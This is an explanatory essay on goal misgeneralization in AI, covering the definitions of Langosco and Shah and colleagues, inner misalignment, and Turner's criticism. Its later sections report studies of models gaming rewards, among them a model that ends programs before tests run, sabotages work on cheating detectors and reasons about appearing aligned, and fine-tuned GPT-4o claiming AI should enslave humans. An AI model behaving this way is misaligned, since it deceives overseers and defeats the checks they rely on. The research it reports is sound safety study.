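Calling the 2022 paper Cambridge's work is also only partly right, because only two of the five authors in the ICML proceedings, Langosco and Krueger, were at the University of Cambridge. The table combines the affiliations and contributions that Langosco and colleagues list in version 3.

| Author | Affiliation | Main contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco | Cambridge | Proposed a demonstration, modified the games with Pfau, trained the series of agents with varied coin and cheese positions |
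| Koch | None listed | Proposed a demonstration, helped set up and train the CoinRun agent |
| Sharkey | Tübingen | Suggested Procgen, thought of the CoinRun test, led the experiments on the actor and critic |
| Pfau | Edinburgh | Modified the games with Langosco, helped set up and train the CoinRun agent |
| Krueger | Cambridge | Proposed the formal definition and the experiment with a growing cheese region, helped write the paper |
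| Orseau | DeepMind | Ran the experiment testing the definition |

The original team met through AI Safety Camp, a program in which people collaborate on AI safety research projects. In the paper, the authors thank the camp's organizers for bringing them together. The camp also helped fund the work, along with Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and the German Research Foundation. Krueger became involved only after the preprint was out. Le, one of the five authors in 2021, is not in the 2022 author list or the statement of contributions.

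The most famous example, the agent that runs past the coin, was Sharkey's idea, and Sharkey was at Tübingen when the revised paper appeared. Cambridge had a larger part in the revision, through Krueger's work on the definition and the writing. But the revision also had an author from DeepMind, so calling one a Cambridge paper and the other a DeepMind paper makes them look more separate than they were.

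### Who should get the credit

Shah proposed the name "goal misgeneralization", but Langosco and colleagues put it in a paper's title before his team did. Langosco and colleagues suggest that Hubinger and colleagues (2019) and Mikulik (2019) were "perhaps the first" to make the underlying distinction explicitly. They credit Hubinger's 2020 post with the use of "objective robustness" for the property that these agents lack.

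They claim to have given the first demonstration in deep reinforcement learning. Their ICML abstract has the slightly more careful phrase "first explicit empirical demonstrations", which Langosco and Sharkey had also used in the 2021 listing. The word "explicit" matters because earlier systems had probably failed in this way without anyone describing it as a distinct kind of failure.

Researchers outside both groups soon adopted the new name. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used it in a title in 2023, as did Trinh and colleagues in 2024 and Abdel Sadek and colleagues in 2025. But they had no shared definition, because the Langosco and DeepMind papers had defined the failure differently.

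## The two definitions compared on hard cases

Suppose the addressee is in a conference room with the door shut, and the delivery robot, which cannot open doors, takes the parcel to the empty desk as usual. This is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but Shah and colleagues' definition makes it a capability generalization failure, because even a robot with the right goal could not have delivered the parcel. The two definitions also use different tests for whether a system has a goal, so they classify some of the examples in the two papers differently.

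### The intentional stance

Koch and colleagues' informal definition of 2021 uses R for the reward function an agent was trained on and R′ for the different one it appears to optimize in a changed environment. They did not want to credit an agent that moves at random with an objective, so they needed to say when an agent "appears to optimize" something. They used Dennett's intentional stance, under which an agent has a goal if describing it that way helps predict its behavior, even if the goal isn't represented anywhere inside the system.

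Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which predicts a system's behavior from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses cases that suit each stance. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, and saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. *Agents and Devices* also considers the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

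A system that merely reacts can therefore have a goal in this sense. Whether it has one also depends partly on the observer. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict people's behavior from physics alone, and who would no more need to mention our beliefs and desires than we need to mention a thermostat's. But for an observer with given knowledge and computing power, which description predicts better is a matter of fact rather than taste.

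### Agents and devices

Koch and colleagues left a formal definition for later work. Langosco and colleagues supplied one in 2022 by adapting the framework of Orseau and colleagues, which compares two kinds of explanation for a system's behavior. A device follows a rule that maps what it observes to an action. An agent has a goal and acts well, though not perfectly, to achieve it. Each kind of explanation gives the observed behavior a probability:

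p_agt(τ) = Σ η_agt(R) × p(τ | R), summed over all candidate reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ η_dev(d) × p(τ | d), summed over all candidate rules d

The trajectory τ is the record of what the system observed and did. The terms p(τ | R) and p(τ | d) are the probabilities that the system would have acted this way if it had been pursuing R or following rule d, respectively. The weights η_agt(R) and η_dev(d) are priors, or how plausible each candidate is before anyone sees the behavior. Each set of weights adds to 1, so p_agt and p_dev are weighted averages, or "mixtures".

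According to Langosco and colleagues, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment is low and the agent mixture explains its behavior there better than the device mixture.

The formula also allows for mistakes. At each step, the imagined agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Since the observer doesn't know ε, the calculation averages over all its values from 0 to 1:

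p(τ | R) = ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | R) dε

This partly solves a problem from 2021, when Koch and colleagues could not say how an observer should tell a mistake from an odd preference. In one path that Orseau and colleagues tested, a system took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. The agent explanation was still better by a factor of about 98,000, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. However, ε represents only random slips. If a delivery robot misreads the same sign every morning and makes the same wrong turn, each repetition will count as further evidence that it has a different goal or is following a rule.

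### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues tested their definition on simulated paths through a grid of 20 × 20 squares. They fixed a start square s and a goal square g, then generated four kinds of behavior:

| Simulated behavior | Path | Square the designers intend |
|---|---|---|
| In distribution | Shortest path from a random start to g | g |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest path from a random start to g | A random square |
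| Capability failure | Random moves for 50 steps from a random start, unless the path meets the route from s to g and follows it | g |
| Robust agent | Shortest path from a random start to the intended square | A random square |

Langosco and colleagues designed the goal misgeneralization paths to resemble that of the mouse that went to the corner where the cheese used to be, and the capability failures to resemble the paths of an agent that has memorized one route and is lost anywhere else. Each candidate goal was to reach a particular square, either one of the accessible squares or the intended one, and all the goals had equal weight. The candidate devices reacted to whether the square directly in front of them was empty, a wall, the start or the goal.

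The results are negative natural logarithms of the two probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, we can convert a pair of these numbers into odds by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of their difference.

| Behavior | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Odds | Odds that rounding allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | e^15.9, about 8 million to 1 for an agent | 4.6 million to 14 million |
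| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | e^3, about 20 to 1 for a device | 7 to 55 |

The odds for the goal misgeneralization paths are so high that rounding makes no practical difference. For the capability failures, odds of 20 to 1 mean a probability of 0.05 that the system is an agent, but the unrounded probability could be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.12.

Langosco and colleagues also print probabilities, but they do not specify how they averaged over the paths, which can affect the result more than rounding does. If the device and agent explanations are equally good on one path and the device explanation is better by 6 on another, the probabilities of an agent are 0.5 and 0.002, which average to about 0.25. Averaging the differences first gives 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.05. A printed probability can therefore differ a good deal from the one we calculate from the printed logarithms,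 even when both are correct.

Both explanations also predict the capability failures poorly. Guessing among the four possible moves with equal probability would score ln 4, or about 1.39, per step, or 69.3 over 50 steps. The device mixture did about as well as guessing, and the agent mixture did slightly worse. Orseau and colleagues found the same pattern with 100 random moves, where the device mixture scored 141.64, the agent mixture 144.11, and guessing would have scored 138.6. "Device" therefore covers both systems that follow a simple rule and systems whose behavior neither mixture predicts well.

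The in-distribution and goal misgeneralization paths are the same, and only the intended square differs. The formal definition uses the comparison of mixtures to test whether the system acts like an agent, and low reward to test whether its goal is wrong. But low reward can have other causes. A person-seeking robot in a building ten times as large may reach most addressees after they have gone home. It receives little reward and clearly acts like an agent, so it satisfies the definition even though its goal is right. The informal version excludes this robot because it requires R′ to differ from R. The formal version could do the same by requiring the best-supported reward function to differ from the intended one. The framework can already check this, since Orseau and colleagues calculate a separate probability for each goal.

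### Capable and consistent

Shah and colleagues define goals in terms of capabilities, without mixtures or priors. A model is *capable* of a task in a given setting if tuning it to perform the task well there is quick compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning can mean rewriting the prompt or training the model further on a small amount of data. The model's behavior is *consistent with a goal* if it performs the corresponding task well without any tuning.

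Under this definition, a model can have several goals at once, and which ones it has depends on the setting. The delivery robot had two goals in the training weeks, finding the addressee and finding the desk, but on the day of the meeting it had only the goal of finding the desk. Shah and colleagues point out that a system's behavior therefore doesn't reveal a unique objective.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when a model in the test setting is capable of pursuing the intended goal, but its behavior is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. They present the capability requirement as an improvement on the earlier definition, because they would count a model's inability to pursue the intended goal as a capability generalization failure.

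This requirement helps to identify the remedy. The robot at the shut door needs an arm, or a way to ask for help, before a better goal would make any difference. But the requirement fits less well with the reason both groups gave for studying the failure, that a competent system with a wrong goal can do great harm. A system that skillfully pursues a harmful goal is just as dangerous if it cannot do the task its designers intended, so the definition without the requirement is more useful for judging danger.

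### Verdicts on the examples

| Case | Langosco and colleagues' definition | Shah and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent that may not recognize a moved coin | Yes, if a goal explains its behavior better than a simple rule | Yes, if it can quickly learn to fetch the coin |
| Maze with color and shape | No verdict until the designers say what they want | The same, but agents that can't see the line are capability failures |
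| Tree Gridworld | Unclear, because there is no separate test | Yes, if it can quickly learn to chop sustainably |
| Gopher's redundant question | Does not apply | Yes |
| Actor and critic with different proxies | Depends only on the actor | Depends on the actor, though the critic may affect tuning |

CoinRun is a surprisingly hard case for Langosco and colleagues' definition. To meet it, "reach the end of the level" has to explain the agent's behavior better than a reactive rule such as "press right and jump at obstacles". The agent ran straight through the permeable end wall, which favors the rule. Orseau and colleagues describe a similar case, a system that turned whenever it met a wall. The device mixture explained its path much better, even though the system could be described as wanting to avoid walls. The goal may still be the better explanation in CoinRun, because the agent responds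 to pictures, and a rule that covered every picture might be as long and unenlightening as AlphaGo's list of numbers. Langosco and colleagues calculated the mixtures for simulated paths in a grid and not for their trained agents, so they did not show that their best-known example meets their own definition.

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the CoinRun failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of fetching the coin. If its internal state does not represent a misplaced coin, as Trinh and colleagues suspected, it may have to learn to see the coin before it can pursue it. Armstrong and colleagues provide some evidence that this can be quick. After an original training run of 200 million steps, their agent collected more coins with only 100,000 further steps in which it was rewarded for the coin. They do not report how much an untrained agent would learn in the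 same 100,000 steps, a comparison the definition requires.

Applying either definition to the maze with color and shape requires knowing what the designers want. Koch and colleagues accepted this in 2021, writing that the agent's choice would be undesirable "if it is a gem-collecting agent". If the designers of the later version say they wanted lines, an agent that heads for the yellow gem has low reward and a clear goal, so Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that some of these agents may be unable to detect a red line. Unless a little extra training would make such an agent notice red, Shah and colleagues would have to call this a capability failure. They could therefore classify two agents differently even if both make the same choice in the same maze.

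Tree Gridworld has no separate test phase, and the agent's reward is at its peak when Shah and colleagues say its goal is wrong. Their definition applies only if the agent could quickly learn to chop sustainably. They say it can chop trees at a given speed, so chopping sustainably would be a matter of choosing a lower speed. The agent took a long time to recover, but it had little to learn from on a board with almost no trees, so the delay is poor evidence of how quickly it could learn on a full one.

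Neither definition separates a wrong goal from a wrong belief, such as a mistaken idea of how fast trees grow back. The framework of Orseau and colleagues can represent the difference, since its agents may have an imperfect model of their environment and update it as they learn. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes a system by a single state that combines beliefs with values. It proves that an observer can always attribute consistently updating beliefs to a system with unlimited capacity to reason. This is not always possible for a limited system, but the paper gives a condition under which it is. If beliefs and goals have to be inferred together, the forest example may not have a single correct diagnosis.

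Gopher falls outside the definition by Langosco and colleagues, which assumes a reward function and an agent that acts in an environment. It is a fairly clear case under DeepMind's definition. Gopher could add 6 and 2, since it gave the right answer after its pointless question, and changing the prompt counts as tuning. Its behavior was consistent with asking at least one question before answering. The case is weaker on harm to the intended goal, because the user still gets the right result after answering one unnecessary question. Neither definition sets a threshold for how bad the outcome has to be.

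The disagreement between the actor and the critic makes little difference to either definition. Both depend on what the system does, which only the actor controls after training. The critic could still affect whether the agent is "quickly tunable", because further training with the same method would rely on the critic's estimates again. A critic that values the end wall might slow that training, though neither group tested this.

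A harder case is the mouse that Mini and colleagues studied, which sometimes pursued the cheese and sometimes the corner. Its behavior may not be consistent with any simple goal in Shah and colleagues' sense. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, which compares mixtures of agents and devices, the result depends on whether the agent is allowed to change goals. Orseau and colleagues tested a path that headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. When they assumed one goal throughout, the device explanation was better by a factor of about a trillion. When they allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent explanation was better by a factor of about 700 trillion. Langosco and colleagues left out this option, so their definition could classify a system with two competing goals as having none.

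### Ascribing goals to anything

The most obvious objection to both definitions is that anything can be said to have a goal. The all-purpose reward from the 2021 dispute, which pays an agent for doing whatever it does, makes every system a perfect optimizer. Armstrong and colleagues show how easily this gets into a formal definition. They say that an agent undergoes goal misgeneralization if some reward function R′ exists for which two conditions hold:

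- In training, the agent behaves approximately like a policy that maximizes R′ and also like one that maximizes the true reward R.
- In the test, it still behaves approximately like a policy that maximizes R′, but no longer like one that maximizes R.

This definition has the advantage of mentioning training, which the formal condition used by Langosco and colleagues does not, but it doesn't restrict R′. If R′ is the all-purpose reward, the robot that turned in circles on the waxed floor satisfies both conditions, because it did its job in training and turning in circles in the test scores well on R′. Any system that learns its task and then fails in a new setting would qualify. Armstrong and colleagues say in the preceding text that the agent "continues to act capably", but their formula does not include this requirement.

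Shah and colleagues exclude such cases by asking for a "non-trivial" task when they select examples. Their formal definition mentions only "some other goal", so readers have to add "non-trivial" themselves and decide what it means.

Orseau and colleagues have a better reply. They accept that every system can be described as an agent or as a device, and ask which description is more useful. A reward function that lists everything the robot does is as long as a rule that lists the same things, so it should get a correspondingly low prior weight and gain no advantage. A reward that is the same whatever the agent does doesn't help either, because it makes all actions equally good. The probability is then split evenly among them, and predictions based on this "goal" are no better than guessing.

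The reply works only if the priors are fair to both kinds of description, which is hard to arrange. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving each description a weight that halves with every additional bit of its length. But a short program could take a goal and work out the best actions for it, so any agent could also be described as a device by a description only slightly longer. They therefore consider a prior that also penalizes devices for computing time. Because their framework does not penalize agents for the time spent planning, everything may then start to look like an agent. To correct this, they suggest penalizing agents more heavily, for example by doubling the effective length of each goal. They do not derive the doubling from anything, and a different penalty would move the boundary between agents and devices.

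### Priors that nobody can calculate

In their most general form, the mixtures include every computable rule and every computable reward function, so no computer can evaluate them. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of priors and the difficulty of the calculation limit their definition. In practice, researchers use a limited set of candidates. Orseau and colleagues used four goals, one for each colored balloon, and about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. Langosco and colleagues used about 400 goals, roughly one per square.

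The length of the list can decide the verdict. Take a system that walks ten steps in a straight line across an open floor to a certain square. With the formula that Orseau and colleagues use for devices, the walk has a probability of 1 in 286. If the system's goal is to reach that square, every step was the best one, and the walk's probability is

∫₀¹ (1 − ε)¹⁰ dε = 1/11.

If the square is one of four candidate goals, its prior weight is 1/4. The agent mixture then gives the walk a probability of at least 1 in 44, and the agent explanation is favored by more than 6 to 1. If the square is one of 400 candidates, its weight is 1/400, and it contributes only 1 in 4,400 to the walk's probability. Other squares further along the same line also fit the walk. Including five of them raises the total to about 1 in 700, so the device explanation is favored by more than 2 to 1 for the same behavior.

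Longer and less regular behavior reduces this problem because the evidence eventually outweighs the priors, which is why the misgeneralizing paths in the gridworld gave such lopsided odds. But those paths led to goals that the researchers had listed. Nobody has a list of every goal that a system might have when it writes software or schedules meetings, and omitting its actual goal could make a capable system look like a device.

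A researcher who already suspects a particular proxy can avoid most of this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, start with a named proxy and ask whether training would ever penalize an agent for following it. Their method needs no prior over goals, but it can't reveal a proxy nobody has thought of.

### How quick is "quickly"?

The definition by Shah and colleagues avoids priors but needs a threshold, which they do not give. They call their account of capability provisional and the meaning of "quick tuning" a "thorny question". For the flight-booking assistant, they assume that anyone can set its three weights directly. The assistant is then capable of choosing the most expensive flight, with weights of 1, 0 and 0, but not the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because none of the weights applies to that feature.

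Neural networks rarely have such convenient weights. We could instead report the tuning a model needs as a fraction of the training it would need from scratch, as the phrase "relative to learning from scratch" suggests. A model that needs a thousandth of that training clearly has most of the skill already, unlike one that needs half. The fraction would not settle the cases in between, but researchers could use it to compare them.

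Large pretrained models raise a further difficulty, because a model that can learn almost any task from a few examples is capable of almost everything under this definition, including tasks at which it currently fails completely. The capability requirement then excludes very little, and whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralization depends almost entirely on whether the model's behavior is consistent with some other goal. For such models the two definitions are more similar, and both depend on judging whether a description in terms of goals predicts what the system will do, which the 2021 preprint left to intuition.

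## Whether goal misgeneralization is the same as inner misalignment

Whether goal misgeneralization is the same as inner misalignment depends largely on the definition of inner alignment, and researchers have used several. Suppose two delivery robots both take parcels to empty desks. One only reacts to what it sees, while the other predicts where each route leads and picks one that ends at a desk. Both show goal misgeneralization, but under the definition Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019, only the second is inner misaligned, because only it searches through options using an objective of its own.

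### The competing answers

Shah and colleagues equate the two. They use three kinds of objective from a 2018 article by DeepMind's safety team:

| Objective | Meaning | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal ("wishes") | The good behavior the designers have in mind | The addressee gets the parcel |
| Design ("blueprint") | The objective actually used to build the system | Reward of 1 when the addressee takes the parcel |
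| Revealed ("behavior") | The objective that best describes what happens | Bring the parcel to the desk |

A gap between the ideal and design objectives is outer misalignment, or specification gaming. A gap between the design and revealed objectives is inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralization.

This scheme is looser than the paper's own definition. It also counts capability failures as inner misalignment, unless the revealed objective must be one the system pursues competently. For example, the objective that best describes the robot on the waxed floor is something like "turn in circles", which differs from the design objective.

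Langosco and colleagues keep the terms apart and write that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". A mesa-optimizer might search for exactly what its designers want, and a system that runs no search can still pursue the wrong goal. Shah's team agrees that no search is needed, but calls mesa-optimization a type of goal misgeneralization. That can't be right as it stands, because running a search is not in itself a failure. Four robots show how the concepts overlap:

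| Robot | Goal misgeneralization | Inner misalignment in the 2019 sense |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts, and goes to the empty desk | Yes | No |
| Plans, and aims for the empty desk | Yes | Yes |
| Plans and aims for desks, but every addressee is at a desk | Not yet | Yes |
| Plans to hand over parcels, and knocks people down on the way | No | No |

The third robot matters most for safety. Its objective is wrong from the start, but its behavior doesn't show this until an addressee leaves the desk. Both papers define goal misgeneralization as something a system does in a new situation, whereas inner misalignment in the 2019 sense is a property the system has all along. The fourth robot illustrates a concern that Langosco and colleagues mention separately, that a mesa-optimizer could pursue the correct objective by undesirable means. Their example is a prediction system that makes its own predictions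 come true.

In a footnote, they concede that under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization, goal misgeneralization might be equivalent to misaligned mesa-optimization.

Hubinger's definition changed after 2020. Alex Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) quotes a later version, in which inner alignment is the problem of finding a training rationale that results in a model that optimizes for the reward function it was trained on. A training rationale is an explanation of why training will produce the desired model. This version no longer mentions mesa-optimizers, so the CoinRun agent counts as an inner alignment failure whether or not it is one. But so does a robot that hands every parcel to the right person by reflex, because it isn't optimizing for anything.

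Ngo and colleagues take a middle position. They say a policy plans toward internally represented goals if it consistently chooses its behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to some favored set of outcomes. For them, inner alignment is the problem of getting policies to learn desirable goals of this kind. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent that plans using one learned model to predict results and another to score them. A single network might also do this implicitly, without separate parts for predicting and scoring. How far existing networks do so was an open question when they wrote, but they cite experiments in which networks with no built-in planner learned to predict the outcomes of actions.

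Under this definition, inner misalignment can also come from a bad reward. Ngo and colleagues list three reasons why a misaligned goal might go along with reward throughout training:

- The reward is wrong in the same way across many tasks. If supervisors often reward answers on the basis of their own false beliefs, a model may learn the goal of being convincing.
- The goal concerns the feedback mechanism itself, such as the number that a supervisor records.
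- Some feature of the environment happens to accompany reward, as the end wall accompanied the coin.

Only the last of these covers the examples in the 2022 papers. "Inner misalignment", as Ngo and colleagues use the term, is not a synonym for goal misgeneralization with a correct reward.

The narrowest answer comes from a forum discussion of the older terms. One participant proposed calling bad behavior an inner alignment problem only if a mesa-optimizer deliberately chose it to further its goals, and an outer alignment problem only if it would have scored well under the training reward or a natural extension of that reward. Under this proposal, anything else is "just a robustness problem, not an alignment problem". The CoinRun agent, the standard illustration of inner misalignment, would most likely count as a robustness problem.

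### Is a low score enough to tell them apart?

The argument that goal misgeneralization differs from specification gaming has three premises: the reward is correct, the behavior scores poorly on it, and the behavior arises because the training data were consistent with more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by score. They classify unintended behavior as specification gaming if it scores highly on the reward, whereas pursuing a misgeneralized goal scores poorly.

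This works well for CoinRun, where anyone can check whether the agent got its 10 points, but less well when an attempt to game the reward fails. Suppose a programming agent tries to overwrite the tests that determine its score, makes a mistake, and gets nothing. The low score makes this look like goal misgeneralization, but the agent was attempting specification gaming. Classifying the behavior therefore requires judging how well it would have scored if it had succeeded, which requires some idea of what the agent was trying to do.

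The premise about the data is also too simple. According to Shah and colleagues, training in Monster Gridworld did contain the information needed to distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, since apples earned points and shields never did. The agent still overvalued shields because doing so worked well enough on short episodes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly found that agents kept following a proxy even though some training levels penalized it. "Underspecified" therefore has to mean that training did not penalize the wrong goal enough, which depends on the learning algorithm and the length of training as well as on the data.

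The word "underspecified" causes further confusion. Shah and colleagues use it for feedback that fits several goals, as opposed to incorrect feedback. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that goal *misspecification* is often due to under-specification, meaning that people stated a goal in a way that allows several interpretations. A reader who relies on the word alone could therefore classify the same failure as either goal misgeneralization or goal misspecification.

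### What "correct" means where nobody gave a reward

In CoinRun, the reward function is code that gives a reward for touching the coin wherever it is, so it is correct even in levels the agent has never seen. Most rewards are harder to check. If people score a system's answers by hand, questions that nobody asked have no scores, so "the reward was correct" can only mean either that the scores they gave were right or that they would have scored other answers correctly.

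These readings can lead to different conclusions about the same system. For example, the company could train its delivery robot twice, with the same random seed and the same deliveries, but with a correct reward function the first time and a buggy one the second. The bug gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot brings a parcel to an empty desk. No desk is empty during the training weeks, so the bug has no effect on training.

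| Reward function | Each successful delivery in training | Empty desk on the meeting day | Name for the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | Goal misgeneralization |
| With the bug | 1 | 1 | Specification gaming |

The two robots received identical rewards in identical situations, so their networks have the same parameters, and their behavior on the meeting day must have the same cause. Yet the score test gives the two failures different names because of a line of code that was never used in training.

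The distinction is therefore a poor guide to why a system went wrong, but it helps predict what more training would do. If the company let both robots keep learning after the meeting, the correct reward would gradually train one to avoid empty desks, while the bug would reinforce the other's visits to them. Engineers whose reward is correct need more varied training situations, but those with the bug have to fix the reward first, because more variety would otherwise make things worse.

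We could avoid the problem by judging a reward function only on the situations that occurred in training. Both robots would then show goal misgeneralization, which fits the cause they share. But a reward function with a disastrous error would count as correct as long as the error never came up in training. The example of lava in a gridworld raised the same difficulty in the dispute over terms.

Rewards written by people are also rarely perfect in the situations that do occur. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. A company might add 0.1 to the reward for reaching the right desk, to help its robot learn faster. If the robot then seeks desks, both the bonus and the addressees' habits encouraged it, so the failure can't be cleanly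 attributed to either the reward or the data.

### When the reward is itself a learned model

Developers of language models often don't write a reward function at all. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which one people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on the reward model. An error can enter at each stage:

| Where the error enters | Example | What to call it |
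|---|---|---|
| People's judgments | They prefer a false answer because it sounds convincing | Specification gaming, if the language model exploits it |
| The reward model | People preferred answers that were both thorough and long, and the reward model learned to favor length | Goal misgeneralization by the reward model, then specification gaming by the language model |
| The language model | People and reward model are right, but the language model learns a proxy | Goal misgeneralization |

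Ngo and colleagues describe real cases of the first two. In one, people judged from video whether a simulated claw had grasped a ball, and the policy learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball so that it looked like a grasp. In the other, language models produced text that scored very highly on a learned reward function but badly with human raters. They call both reward hacking, another name for specification gaming.

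That description of the second kind is incomplete, because the same bad answer gets two names depending on where we draw the boundary of the "system". If we take the human comparisons as the specification, the reward model has learned the wrong one of several rules that fit them. If we take the reward model as the specification, the language model has followed it exactly.

The flight-booking assistant has the same structure. Shah and colleagues call its weights a learned reward. The assistant maximizes this reward without error, so the wrong goal is in the reward. They count this as goal misgeneralization because they treat the learned reward as part of the assistant and Alice's past choices as the feedback. That is reasonable, but someone who bought the learned reward from another company and built a booking system around it would call the result a bad specification.

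### Turner's criticism

All of these answers depend on judging a trained system against the reward it was trained on. Alex Turner, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argued against this approach in two essays.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) considers a person who presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. The update strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as recognizing trash and grasping it. Computations about the button or the reward played no part in the action, so there is no particular reason to expect the update to strengthen them. Turner concludes that reward "chisels" habits of computation into an agent and is not, in general, something the agent will come to pursue.

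Turner grants that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies the reward. The goal misgeneralization papers describe the same ambiguity, but they treat the intended goal as what training was meant to instill and a proxy as a departure from it. On Turner's account, the reward does not specify which goal was intended, so it would be surprising if the agent simply adopted the reward as its goal.

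*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* turns this into an argument against the whole division. Its target is a strategy in which developers capture what they want in an objective, train a system on it, and make the system care only about that objective. The argument runs as follows:

1. A system that cares only about the objective cares about high scores, and not about the thing the score is supposed to measure.
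2. If any input gets a high score for the wrong reason, a capable system of this kind will look for it. Turner is 95% confident that such inputs will always exist for real tasks.
3. The objective must therefore withstand attack by a highly intelligent adversary, and nobody knows how to write one that does, even for a goal as simple as making diamonds.
4. Training doesn't need such an objective. A chisel doesn't have to look like the statue, and a reward doesn't have to express the goal that it helps to instill.

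He adds that people care about their friends, not about the reward signals in their own brains. If so, human values, the only human-compatible values we know of, are inner alignment failures. He counts this as about one bit of evidence against the inner and outer framing, enough to double the odds against it.

The human case shows another difference between the two terms. If a robot trained with the reward function that rewards empty desks learns to find people anyway, it is inner misaligned because it doesn't pursue what it was rewarded for, but it does what its designers want. Researchers can use the terms interchangeably only when the reward is correct, because then failing to adopt it is the same as failing to do what the designers want.

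One commenter replied to Turner that the learning algorithm's target is reward, while the trained policy's target may be something else, and thought the title blurred the two. Another noted that an agent that plans by maximizing a reward function does have reward as its target. PlaNet fits this description fairly well, though it maximizes its own prediction of reward, which could still be higher for desks.

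The writer gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, which led another forum user to ask, in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, for proofs or experiments showing how broad that range is. In September 2023 Turner added a note that his essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the world. PPO, the algorithm that trained the 2021 agents, is one of them. Developers have also used PPO on language models, so the narrower claim still covers much of what they do. But Turner had written in the original essay that starting from a pretrained language model changes which computations are present when reinforcement learning begins, and that he had not analyzed this. A model that has read about graders, tests and rewards could already have computations about reward that training could then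 strengthen.

Some of the disagreement over inner and outer alignment disappears under weaker definitions. Paul Christiano, whose description of the strategy the second essay quotes, commented on a draft that a reward need only track human preferences so closely in reachable situations that the agent can't predict where the two differ. Hubinger endorsed an imagined dialogue about a trainer who watches an AI system through a window and rewards it for reaching gold coins, calling the dialogue "pretty reasonable". In it, the system could fool the trainer with a fake display, but this doesn't matter if training has produced a system that cares about gold coins. The fictional Hubinger adds that in reality the trainer would need more rewards to rule out silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception.

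That addition brings back the problem called goal misgeneralization. If every disk in training is gold, a system that seeks gold and one that seeks disks earn the same reward, whether we think of reward as a goal or as a chisel. Turner complains of a "misplaced emphasis" on objective robustness, and he has a good case against making reward-seeking the standard of success. His case is weaker against the description of the failure, because we can say that the mouse went to the wrong corner without assuming that a better mouse would have wanted reward.

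### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

Language models provided harder cases in 2025. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. A model trained on the same insecure code, but with the user requesting it for a computer security class, did not become broadly misaligned.

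This is much like goal misgeneralization. The fine-tuning examples fit both "write insecure code" and "be malicious", and the model generalized something like the second to conversations unlike anything in its fine-tuning. The comparison run supports this reading because it used the same code and changed only what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

Other parts of the definition fit badly. The researchers chose training examples that showed bad behavior, so calling the specification correct is odd. It would be correct only if the intended goal was to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before. A single goal is also hard to attribute to a model that gave acceptable answers about 80% of the time. Langosco and colleagues' definition does not apply, because there was no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues' definition fits only partly. The model could clearly give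 good answers, as GPT-4o had before, but its behavior is only loosely consistent with malice as a goal. This is better described as a related failure of generalization than as a clear instance of goal misgeneralization.

The second case starts from specification gaming. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments that they knew to be vulnerable to such cheating. One trick was to end the program before any test had run, with a signal that meant success. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the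 time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned.

The cheating is specification gaming, because it earned full reward. The coding environments never rewarded the sabotage, however, and the model did it in a situation unlike those it had trained on. The sabotage looks like the result of a misgeneralized goal, except that the goal came from a flawed reward. Shah and colleagues exclude this case by assuming correct feedback, while Ngo and colleagues include it in their first route to misaligned goals.

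One result suggests that the two problems are separate even here. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but the broader misbehavior fell by 75 to 90%. Both versions learned to exploit the same flaw, but the cheating implied something different about the kind of system each one was. The flawed reward therefore did not determine the model's wider goal, much as a correct reward does not. Fixing the reward would have prevented both problems, but a developer who cannot find every flaw can still influence how the resulting behavior generalizes.

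### Reward tampering

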